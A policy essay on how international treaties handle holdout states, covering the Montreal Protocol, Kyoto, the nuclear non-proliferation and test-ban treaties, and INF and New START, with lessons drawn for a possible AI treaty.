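The minimum participation clause, in the UN Environment Programme's *Article 16*, required ratification by at least 11 states or regional organizations that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. The OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) gives that year's figures for 20 large consumers. The United States accounted for 32% of their total and the European Community for 30%. If either had refused to ratify, nearly all the others would have had to ratify before the treaty could take effect.

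China accounted for 4% of consumption and India for 0.2%, so the treaty could take effect without them, as it did in January 1989. But by 1994 China's consumption had nearly doubled and India's had nearly tripled. A threshold based on past consumption brings in the countries that cause most of the problem now, but it can miss those that will cause it later. An AI treaty with a threshold based on existing computing power would have the same weakness.

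Article 4 cut off trade between members and outsiders in stages:

| Date | What members had to stop |
|---|---|
| January 1990 | Importing the main CFCs and halons from outsiders |
| January 1993 | Exporting these chemicals to outsiders |
| By May 1993 | Importing listed products that contained them, such as refrigerators and air conditioners |
| August 1993 | Trading with outsiders in the chemicals added to the treaty in 1990 |
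| Never adopted | Importing products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics |

The original version, UNEP's *Article 4*, applied the export ban only to developing countries, but the 1990 amendments extended it to all members. It also let an outsider keep trading if the outsider had submitted data showing that it fully complied with the treaty's limits and a meeting of the parties found that it did. The penalty therefore fell on countries that kept using the chemicals, and a government that objected only to signing could avoid it. Under the tobacco settlement, by contrast, manufacturers outside it owed escrow deposits however they behaved.

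Poorer countries got easier terms. Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person could delay its cuts by ten years, as long as it stayed below that level. China, with about 1.1 billion people, could therefore have raised its consumption to 330,000 tons a year, seven times its 1986 level and nearly as much as the United States used that year.

The parties could also tighten the limits without asking every member to ratify the change. Two-thirds of them can vote for an "adjustment", which binds all members six months later, including those that voted against it, because each member accepted this rule on joining, as with a bond's collective action clause. DeSombre (2000) notes in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that many of the most dramatic changes were made this way. The original treaty required rich countries to halve their use of the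 main CFCs by the late 1990s, and adjustments turned this into a complete phase-out by 1996. In practice the parties have made these decisions by consensus, according to the OECD.

Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the members that ratify it. But Article 4 of the current text, published by UNEP, treats a member that hasn't accepted the limits on a chemical as a non-party for trade in that chemical. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the original treaty but only 72 had ratified the 1992 amendment. The other 91 faced trade bans on some of the chemicals that amendment added.

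### How China and India came to join

Few developing countries were interested at first. By the 1989 negotiations in London, Mexico, Nigeria and Venezuela were the only major CFC users among them that had joined, according to DeSombre. China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. Both argued that rich countries had caused the problem and should pay to fix it.

Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, reports a projection that consumption in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could add CFC production equal to the world's 1986 total, even if all four kept to the treaty's easier limits. China and India could therefore cancel out much of what the members had achieved, which gave the two countries a strong position as holdouts.

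In 1989 China proposed an international fund, and the parties agreed to one in London in June 1990. The Multilateral Fund would cover the extra costs of compliance for developing countries, such as converting a refrigerator factory. The OECD puts the initial budget at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, with another $80 million to cover China and India if they joined. India had wanted $1 billion, according to The Hindu.

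The two countries' delegates responded immediately. In UNEP's *Report of the Second Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), India's representative says that the original text discriminated against developing countries, that the new one met many of their concerns, and that she would recommend that her government sign it. China's representative says much the same about ratification. China joined in June 1991. The parties met that month, welcomed its decision and raised the Fund's budget to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991). India joined in June 1992.

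China had more reasons to join than India. Its refrigerator makers exported their products and wanted access to the new chemicals, and its environment agency expected to gain staff and authority by running the Fund's projects. About two-thirds of India's users were small or informal businesses that the government did not know how to find or convert. Indian officials also worried about depending on foreign companies for the new chemicals. Pfluger concludes that payments were the main reason both countries joined, and that India also wanted to avoid trade sanctions.

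| Date | Parties | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| June 1990 | 60 | The parties agreed to create the Fund |
| June 1991 | More than 70 | China joined |
| September 1997 | 163 | South Korea and India had joined in 1992 |
| September 1999 | 170 | Developing countries' first limits had just taken effect |
| September 2009 | 196 | East Timor joined, making membership universal |

The Fund also gave countries less reason to avoid building factories if they knew that others would pay to close them. The drafters had not fully expected this. In 1996 China applied for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The Fund's executive committee eventually refused to pay for this kind of project and stopped funding the conversion or closure of plants built after August 1995. But by 1999 China was making 90% of the world's halons, according to DeSombre, who feared that large producers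 would use their new capacity to demand more money.

The rich countries kept paying, even though in Barrett's model a member that pays others to join is tempted to leave and let the rest pay. The trade bans may also have helped here, because a rich country that left to save its contribution would have lost access to the other members' markets.

### What made the difference

Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, attributes participation mainly to the trade bans. The threat to ban trade was believable because carrying it out would also have helped the members. If they kept buying refrigerators from countries outside the treaty, factories could move to those countries, and the members would lose the jobs without protecting the ozone layer. Barrett adds that the threat was enough and the members never had to carry it out.

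South Korea is the best example. Its CFC production was growing fast enough that it could probably have become self-sufficient, and it expected switching to substitutes to cost much more than the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund would pay. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and factories used CFCs to clean circuit boards. It joined the Protocol in February 1992.

The ban that threatened these exports never took effect. In 1993 a panel of experts advised against it because CFCs used as a solvent leave no detectable trace in the finished product. By then South Korea had joined. A ban in an AI treaty on goods designed with a non-party's AI would have the same difficulty, since inspecting a drug or a computer program does not show which model helped to design it.

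China, South Korea and India had all joined before the bans on exporting CFCs to non-parties and on importing products that contained CFCs came into force in 1993. These dates fit Barrett's argument, but they also fit the view that money persuaded the countries to join. DeSombre points out that the trade bans were in the treaty from the start and did not persuade China or India. Both could make their own CFCs, and if they had stayed out together, they could have supplied other non-parties.

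The OECD combines the two explanations, though it says their effects cannot be separated exactly. The Fund brought in China and India, and the trade bans then made staying out costly for almost everyone else. Suppose staying out saves a country 10, and losing all its foreign trade in refrigerators would cost it 25. If members account for 30% of that trade, the ban costs the country only 7.5, so it stays out. If two large countries join and the share rises to 50%, the ban costs 12.5 and the country joins. Each new member raises the cost for the countries still outside. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes this as a tipping point. I find this account the most convincing because it explains why the bans had little effect on developing countries before 1990 and much more afterwards.

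A rival explanation, which is partly right, is that the treaty was easy because substitutes were cheap and the largest producers stood to gain. DuPont, the leading US producer, supported international limits before the treaty was signed, partly because it expected strict US rules and wanted its foreign competitors to face them too. It could also sell the replacements. Barrett agrees that the starting conditions were unusually favorable because the health benefits were large and the costs modest.

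But the substitutes were neither ready nor cheap in 1987. DuPont had stopped looking for most of them at the start of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when negotiations were under way. Many sold for five to ten times the price of the CFCs they replaced, according to DeSombre. Companies developed them because the treaty guaranteed customers. The United States also taxed the main CFCs, at $5.35 per pound by 1995, which made the substitutes competitive.

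In *The Voluntary Provision of a Pure Public Good* (1997), the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler used statistical evidence to argue that the cuts countries made in the late 1980s were consistent with each acting in its own interest. If so, the original treaty mostly recorded what rich countries would have done anyway. This doesn't explain why South Korea or India joined later.

### Cheating by members

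A ban on trade with non-members does not stop members from cheating. In the 1990s, smugglers traded an estimated 20,000 tons of ozone-destroying chemicals a year. Developing countries could still make CFCs legally, and smugglers could pass off new CFCs as recycled ones, which were exempt from the limits.

A more serious failure came later and involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used to make foam. The treaty required every country to stop producing it by 2010. In 2018 the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that global emissions had risen by about 25% since 2012, which suggested that someone was making it again. The following year Matthew Rigby and colleagues used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already found Chinese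 foam makers who said they used CFC-11 because it was cheaper.

China had been a party for more than 20 years, so Article 4 did not apply. The Chinese government inspected foam makers and prosecuted some of the people responsible, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. International pressure probably helped, and so did the fact that the gas reached monitoring stations hundreds of miles away even when factories hid their production from inspectors. A secret AI training run releases nothing comparable that would let distant observers detect it.

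### Chemical weapons and the threat to US exports

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses trade limits in a similar way. It bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. Because many ingredients of these weapons also have peaceful uses, it sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, and limits trade with outsiders in each:

- Members may not trade Schedule 1 chemicals, which include nerve agents and have few peaceful uses, with outsiders at all.
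- From April 2000, three years after the treaty took effect, they could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals, which have some commercial uses, with outsiders.
- They may export Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry uses in large quantities, only if the buyer's government certifies that the purpose is peaceful.

The treaty needed ratification by any 65 countries to take effect. It reached that number by late 1996 and was due to take effect on April 29, 1997, whether or not the US Senate approved it. If the Senate refused, US companies would be based in a country outside the treaty.

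The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade body, warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports, and it lobbied for a treaty that would subject their factories to inspection. The Senate approved ratification by 74 votes to 26, five days before the deadline. The threatened loss was only about 1% of US chemical exports, and the industry had supported the treaty since the negotiations, so the trade limits can't explain all of its support. But they gave companies a commercial reason to care about the deadline.

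The limits in the Chemical Weapons Convention have less influence on a government that wants chemical weapons. Syria stayed out for 16 years after the treaty took effect. It joined in 2013, after a nerve agent attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. Egypt and North Korea have never signed, and Israel has signed but not ratified.

### Kyoto and the price of Russia's signature

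The Kyoto Protocol required industrialized countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5% on average between 2008 and 2012, but set no limits for developing countries. In July 1997, five months before the final negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the US economy or bind the United States without also setting commitments for developing countries. President Bill Clinton's administration signed the treaty but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001.

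Kyoto's minimum participation clause then gave Russia considerable leverage. The treaty needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialized countries that together produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide in 1990. The United States produced 36% and Russia 17%. The other industrialized countries accounted for 64% without the United States but only 47% without Russia as well, so once the United States was out, the treaty could not take effect unless Russia ratified it.

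Russia benefited from this position. In 2001 the other countries nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said this would help Kyoto's prospects. Russia ratified the treaty in November, and it took effect in February 2005.

It is hard to say how much of this was in exchange for ratification, since Russia had wanted to join the WTO anyway. Russia also stood to gain from Kyoto itself. Its economy had collapsed after 1990, so by 2005 its emissions were 29% below its limit, and it could sell its unused allowance to other countries. Barrett points out that a buyer could then meet its own target without anyone cutting emissions.

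Canada and Japan, which feared losing industry to non-parties after the US refusal, also insisted on generous credit for their forests. Barrett observes that these concessions increased participation by reducing what the treaty achieved.

Canada still didn't comply with the Kyoto Protocol. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but in 2005 they were 25% above that level. The planned penalty would have required a country to make up any excess emissions in the next period, plus 30%. But each country had to agree to its own limit for that period, so it could ask for one high enough to cancel the penalty, or refuse to sign. Canada announced in December 2011 that it was leaving, and left a year later. Its environment minister said that complying would have cost about C$14 billion.

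Barrett contrasts Canada's case under Kyoto with a dispute over US steel tariffs. The WTO ruled against the tariffs in 2003, and the European Union prepared its own tariffs on politically sensitive goods such as Florida citrus fruit. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The European Union could impose its penalty itself, whereas under Kyoto Canada would have had to carry out the penalty against itself.

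### Emissions that move to outsiders

When a treaty's members limit their emissions, emissions elsewhere may rise, which economists call leakage. A steel mill in a member country may close while one outside expands to replace it. Members may also burn less oil and coal, which lowers world prices and encourages outsiders to burn more. If members cut 100 tons and outsiders emit 12 tons more as a result, the leakage rate is 12%.

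Leakage is different from free riding, though the two can occur together. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, divide a country's response to emissions cuts elsewhere into three effects. The country may cut less because others have reduced the danger (free riding), it may produce more energy-intensive goods because others produce fewer (leakage), and it may be willing to spend more or less on the environment because its income has changed.

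Most estimates suggest that leakage offsets only part of the members' effort. Christoph Böhringer and colleagues compared 12 economic models in 2012 and found leakage rates of 5% to 19%, with an average of 12%. In *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (2015), Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr used data on actual trade to estimate that Kyoto caused an increase of about 8% in the carbon emitted in making the goods that countries with limits imported from countries without them. This suggests that some production moved, although it isn't a leakage rate.

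The Montreal Protocol avoided part of this problem by limiting both production and consumption, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. If a country closed its CFC factory and imported the chemical instead, the imports still counted toward its consumption limit. The Kyoto Protocol counted only emissions released within a country's borders, so a country could lower its reported emissions by replacing domestic steel with imports.

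Members can deal with leakage by taxing imports according to their emissions, or with free riding by penalizing countries that stay out. Barrett explains why neither is easy. An accurate tax requires knowing how a factory made its product, because making two identical steel beams can produce very different emissions. A general trade penalty is simpler, but it has to be severe to change a country's climate policy, and severe threats are harder to believe. Countries that think the treaty is unfair may also retaliate.

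### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that countries form a club with a minimum carbon price, which each member could impose through a tax or by selling emission permits. Members would penalize outsiders by charging the same tariff on all imports from them, including goods that cause few emissions.

Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions. Each region compares the cost of cutting its emissions with the cost of the tariffs it would face outside the club. He looked at carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 per ton of carbon dioxide and tariffs from zero to 10%. Without a tariff, no club that made significant cuts was stable. Tariffs of a few percent were enough to sustain a large club at carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, but even a 10% tariff was not enough at $100.

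An example shows why a higher carbon price requires a much higher tariff. Suppose that joining at a price of $25 costs a country $4 billion a year, and that each percentage point of tariff costs it $2 billion. Any tariff above 2% makes joining worthwhile. If the cost of cutting emissions rises with the square of the carbon price, joining at $50 costs $16 billion and requires a tariff above 8%. Joining at $100 costs $64 billion and requires a tariff above 32%.

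The penalty is more credible in Nordhaus's model than in Barrett's example, where punishing an outsider could hurt the members. A large club can gain from a moderate tariff, because foreign sellers lower their prices to keep their customers. But Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate with tariffs. He also acknowledged that the club would need changes to international trade law, which generally forbids such tariffs.

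Export controls on advanced chips are more selective than a tariff on everything a country sells, because they withhold something AI developers need.

### The EU's carbon border charge

The European Union charges importers for the emissions from producing certain goods. Its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism covers iron and steel, aluminum, cement, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. Importers have had to report emissions since October 2023, and they owe money on goods imported since January 1, 2026. They will start buying certificates for their 2026 imports in February 2027. Importers of less than 50 tons a year are exempt, except for electricity and hydrogen. The exemption covers about 90% of importers but about 1% of the emissions.

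The charge matches what EU producers pay for emission permits. Because EU producers still receive some permits free, importers get a similar deduction, which shrinks from 97.5% of a benchmark in 2026 to zero in 2034. Suppose a ton of imported steel caused 2 tons of emissions, the benchmark is 1.5 tons and a permit costs €80. The importer would owe about €43 in 2026 and €160 in 2034. If the steel's country of origin already charged its producers €30 per ton of emissions, the 2034 bill would fall to €100.

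That deduction gives other governments a reason to introduce a carbon price, since they can collect money that would otherwise go to the EU. But the EU's charge is a much weaker penalty than Nordhaus's tariff, because it applies to a few products and a country that exports little of them to Europe can ignore it.

India calls the charge unfair to developing countries, which have contributed less to climate change, and China has questioned whether it complies with trade rules. Russia started a WTO dispute over it in May 2025. The United States pressed for easier treatment of its companies, and in August 2025 the EU promised to work on more flexibility. An outsider with enough economic power can negotiate over the penalty, which makes the penalty less credible.

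There is some evidence that the border charge has changed policy. Turkey, which sells much of its steel and aluminum to the EU, passed a law in July 2025 creating a carbon market, and its government had cited the charge as a reason. Britain agreed in May 2025 to work towards linking its carbon market to the EU's, which would let the two exempt each other's goods. China extended its own market to steel, cement and aluminum in 2025, but it had planned to do so for years, so the charge may have affected only the timing.

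Companies can also respond without reducing their emissions. A steelmaker with one clean mill and one dirty mill can send the clean steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere.

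## Nuclear treaties and the states that never joined

Every country eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, but India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and North Korea left it and built nuclear weapons. The NPT has still lasted since 1970, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Outsiders did more damage to two other kinds of nuclear agreement. A 30-year-old ban on nuclear tests has not taken effect because nine states have not ratified it. The last treaty limiting US and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026, after US officials complained that it left out China.

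### The bargain and the states that refused it

The NPT treats its members unequally. Five of them, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. They promise not to help other countries get nuclear weapons, and to negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons. They also accept safeguards, which are inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts civilian nuclear material to weapons. In return they keep the right to civilian nuclear power, and they get some assurance that their neighbors are not building nuclear weapons either.

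India objected that the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons without a deadline for giving them up. It also had a military reason to stay out, since it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China tested a bomb two years later. Pakistan would not join unless India did. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, and its governments have argued that peace in the region must come first. The treaty recognizes only countries that tested a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so none of the three can now join without disarming.

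North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. After inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, it gave notice in 1993 that it would leave, then suspended the notice one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving and had only that one day of notice left to serve. It tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The treaty lets a member leave on three months' notice if that member decides that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, and does not require it to return the technology it acquired as a member. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) gives the number of parties as 191, which still includes North Korea because the other parties have never agreed on its status.

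### India and the suppliers

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it described as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The test did not violate the NPT because India had never joined the treaty.

A gap in the treaty also gave non-parties an advantage when buying nuclear equipment. A member selling to them had to require safeguards on what it sold, but not on the rest of the buyer's program. A non-party could therefore import an inspected reactor and run an uninspected one next to it, which a non-nuclear member could not do.

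Seven supplier countries began meeting in London in 1975 to agree on common export rules, and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. France took part even though it did not join the NPT until 1992. That year, after inspectors had uncovered a secret weapons program in Iraq, the group tightened its rules considerably. Members would sell reactors, fuel and other listed items to a country outside the five nuclear-weapon states only if it accepted safeguards on all its nuclear activities.

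This penalty for staying outside the treaty hurt India, which has little uranium of its own, but India valued its weapons more than the fuel. It tested again in May 1998, and Pakistan tested its first bombs the same month. By 2008, fuel shortages had cut India's power reactors to roughly half of their capacity.

In 2005 President George W. Bush offered India civilian nuclear trade. The suppliers' group, which decides by consensus, first had to exempt India from the 1992 rule. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand resisted until India publicly repeated its promise not to test, and the group granted the waiver in September 2008. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under permanent safeguards by 2014, keep its moratorium on testing, follow the group's export rules and withhold the most sensitive technology from countries that lacked it. The other eight reactors and all its military plants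 stayed outside the safeguards.

Critics said that the waiver rewarded a holdout, because India got nuclear trade that other countries had earned by giving up the bomb. South Africa had dismantled six weapons before it joined the NPT in 1991, and Argentina and Brazil had given up their nuclear ambitions. Imported fuel also frees domestic uranium for weapons. A country that mines 400 tons a year and needs 350 for its power reactors has 50 left for bombs. If it imports 250 tons for its inspected reactors, it has 300 tons left for bombs without breaking any promise.

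Supporters replied that the penalty had failed for decades and that partial rules were better than none. India accepted more inspections and formal export controls. But six of the 14 reactors were already under safeguards or due to be, so the plan added only eight. India had also already stopped testing in 1998 and had a fairly good record of not exporting weapons technology. The waiver put existing restraint into writing without limiting how many warheads India could build.

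The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that India's arsenal has grown from about 70 warheads in 2008 to about 180. That growth alone does not show that the waiver caused it, because Pakistan's arsenal grew from about 60 to 170 without one. China has since sold Pakistan more reactors, arguing that they were covered by an agreement made before China joined the suppliers' group.

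The critics are right about the terms, since India gave up little for what it received. Their larger fear was that others would copy India, but no member has left the NPT to seek a similar deal, probably because few countries could expect one. India had a huge market, and Washington wanted it as a counterweight to China. India is still not a member of the suppliers' group. It applied in 2016, and China has blocked it on the grounds that it is outside the NPT.

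### Why the treaty survived

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. One reason this did not happen is that most countries could not have built them. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and making either requires large, expensive plants. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty therefore gave up almost nothing by promising not to build a bomb, and the treaty had to restrain only the few dozen countries that might have managed it.

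Those countries usually needed foreign equipment. In the 1970s, under US pressure, France dropped plans to sell plutonium extraction plants to South Korea and then Pakistan. But export controls could not stop a determined outsider forever. The Pakistani engineer A.Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, and Pakistan bought many of the parts from European companies. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

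Alliances reduced the demand for nuclear weapons. West Germany, Japan and South Korea could rely on American protection, and in the 1970s US officials warned South Korea that building a bomb would put that protection at risk. The alliance therefore served as a reward for staying in the treaty and a penalty for breaking it. India, Pakistan and Israel had no comparable guarantee.

The NPT can also tolerate some failure. Nine nuclear powers are more dangerous than five, but the treaty still benefits its members if it keeps the number below 25. Several proposed AI treaties borrow from nuclear verification, and the most advanced AI chips also come from a few suppliers. But the NPT's survival is less reassuring if a single AI developer outside an agreement could cause a catastrophe for everyone.

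### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. On May 22, 2026, after four weeks in New York, they failed to agree on one for the third time in a row.

Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the deadlock mainly to a line saying that Iran can never "seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told them that the United States insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned US and Israeli attacks on its safeguarded nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, never submitted the text for adoption. Negotiators had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected.

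Members caused most of this failure. The five nuclear-weapon states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) puts part of the blame on their resistance. But states outside the treaty have repeatedly complicated these conferences. The 2015 meeting collapsed when the United States blocked a plan that would have put pressure on Israel by starting talks on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction.

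The treaty's obligations remain in force without a final document. Still, the bargain depends on non-nuclear members believing they are getting something in return, and Viet called a third failure "disastrous for this regime". The next conference is in 2031.

### How 44 states got a veto over the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. Its negotiators worked in the Conference on Disarmament, where every member had to agree, and India refused. According to IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026), the talks ended without unanimity in August 1996, and the UN General Assembly voted to adopt the text on September 10.

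That vote got around India's veto over the text, but India could still keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it. As Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains, the treaty takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in its annex have ratified it. These were the members of the Conference that had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, Russia and China in particular had wanted to make sure the ban would also bind India, Pakistan and Israel.

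There was a sensible reason for such a clause. A country that stops testing may fall behind a rival that continues, so it wants the rival bound first. But requiring every listed state to ratify makes failure likely even if most are willing. If each of the 44 had an independent 95% chance of ratifying, the chance of all of them doing so would be only about 10%. The ozone treaty's minimum participation clause instead required the parties to account for a set share of world consumption, and named no country.

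As of September 2026, 188 countries had signed the test ban and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The nine missing from the list of 44 are:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |
| Signed but not ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then revoked ratification in 2023 | Russia |

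The US Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. Opponents argued that it would make the US arsenal harder to modernize and that other countries could cheat without getting caught. The treaty's entry-into-force clause lets each of the required states block it but does little to encourage them to join. China has little reason to ratify before the United States, and Pakistan has little reason to ratify before India. They also lose little by waiting, because the other nuclear powers have mostly stopped testing anyway.

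### A test ban without a treaty in force

The ban works better in practice than its legal status suggests. Countries carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions before the ban, but North Korea is the only country known to have tested this century, and its last test was in September 2017. The treaty's monitoring network, which detects explosions and samples the air for radioactive traces, operates provisionally. In the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director, Daryl Kimball, calls it more effective than the negotiators expected.

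National moratoriums lack the "permanent and legally binding effect" of a treaty in force, according to a 2025 conference paper published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Nobody can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspected test site until the treaty takes effect.

The lack of inspections became a serious problem in 2026. President Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test its weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary quickly denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and by late September 2026 there had been none. In February 2026 the State Department's arms control chief, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and of muffling it to hide it from seismic monitors (DiNanno, 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). Russia and China deny having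 tested (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

According to Kimball, data for that day from the monitoring network and other seismic stations are inconclusive. An inspection might have helped to settle the question, but the accuser and the accused are both among the nine states blocking the inspection rules from taking effect. At the NPT conference in May, most members defeated US attempts to remove support for the test ban from the draft. The United States, Britain and France endorsed voluntary measures to improve the detection of small tests, none of which would require anyone to ratify the treaty.

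### China and the end of the INF Treaty

China was also the non-party at issue in the arguments over US-Russian limits. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles, nuclear or conventional, with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The two countries destroyed a total of 2,692 missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Withdrawal* (2018).

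China was free to build such missiles, and it built many. Inkstick's *this china stuff seems like it might be bs* quotes Admiral Harry Harris, a former head of US forces in the Pacific, as saying that 95% of China's missiles would violate the treaty if China were a member. Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, and it left in August 2019.

The United States' formal reason for withdrawing from the INF Treaty was Russian cheating. It had accused Russia since 2014 of testing a banned cruise missile, and alleged in 2017 that Russia had begun deploying it. Trump also cited China, and *Trump to Withdraw U.S. From INF Treaty* (Reif, 2018) quotes him saying it was "unacceptable" for the United States to obey the limits if Russia and China were building such missiles.

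There is good evidence that China was a real motive for some officials. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, had called for withdrawal in 2011, before the dispute with Russia became public. He argued that neither Washington nor Moscow should accept "a treaty that binds them alone", according to DW's *Trump's INF exit*. *Trump's Plan to Leave a Major Arms Treaty With Russia* (Seligman, 2018) reported that current and former officials saw the move partly as a way to strengthen conventional forces near China. In 2024 the United States sent the Philippines a launcher for missiles in the range the treaty had banned, which also supports this view.

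China's missiles did not require the United States to leave the INF Treaty. General Paul Selva, the second-highest US military officer, told Congress in 2017 that air- and sea-launched weapons, which the treaty allowed, could already hit the same targets in China as the ground-launched missiles it banned. The Arms Control Association's *Trump's Counterproductive Decision to "Terminate" the INF Treaty* (2018) reports this testimony and adds that neither Washington nor Moscow had made a serious effort to extend the ban to other countries. China had reason to refuse anyway, because the treaty would have banned most of its missiles. China was one reason the United States wanted to leave, and Russia's violation of the treaty gave it legal and political grounds to do so.

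### New START expires

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, meaning those on long-range missiles and bombers. On-site inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits. The treaty allowed only one extension, which expired on February 5, 2026.

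In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe New START's limits informally for another year. Trump called this a "good idea", but his government never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. The Associated Press' *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty* (2026) reported that the treaty's expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without caps for the first time in more than half a century.

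DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament the next day that a treaty with only one other nuclear power was "simply inappropriate in 2026". He said China was on course for more than 1,000 warheads by 2030 and had used the period of US and Russian restraint to expand. He also complained about Russia's short-range nuclear weapons and new delivery systems, which New START did not cover. Unlike the 1936 naval treaty, New START had no clause that let members raise their limits if an outsider built up its forces. A member that thought the limits too low could only negotiate new ones or withdraw.

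The concern about China was real, and a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress had concluded in 2023 that the United States needed to prepare for two nuclear rivals of similar strength. But this concern better explains why the United States sought a different treaty than why it did not accept one more year of the old limits. The analyst Pavel Podvig, quoted in The Moscow Times (2026), saw no reason why the United States could not keep the limits while pursuing a deal with China. Even China's predicted arsenal in 2030 would be smaller than the number of warheads that New START let the United States deploy, and the United States had more in storage. Trump had said in January that he "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese".

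Ending the limits could also make the outsider problem worse. Kimball argues that if the United States and Russia deploy more warheads, China will probably speed up its own buildup because it wants to be able to withstand an American attack and respond.

China said that the two largest nuclear powers must cut first. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach* suggests a compromise that would freeze everyone's strategic launchers at existing numbers, which are just under 800 each for Russia and the United States and about 550 for China. Those numbers are close to the 5:5:3 battleship ratio that Japan accepted in 1922 and abandoned in 1936. China could object, as Japan did, to making its inferior position permanent.

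Russia said in February that it would keep to the old limits only as long as the United States did. On November 19, 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). Xi's published remarks left out China's usual demand for deep cuts first, which may mean China has become more flexible. But Trump said that morning that China wanted the United States to give up 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to China's buildup, which he called "a hard thing".

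The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there was still no basis for formal disarmament talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026). The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that by December there were no negotiations in either format.

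## The landmine ban and the talks on autonomous weapons

The nuclear test ban treaty is still not in force after 30 years because its drafters required certain states to ratify it first. In 1997 the governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel landmines instead wrote a treaty that the largest military powers could neither weaken nor delay, and accepted that those powers would stay out. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons now have to decide whether to do the same.

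### Why the mine ban left the consensus forum

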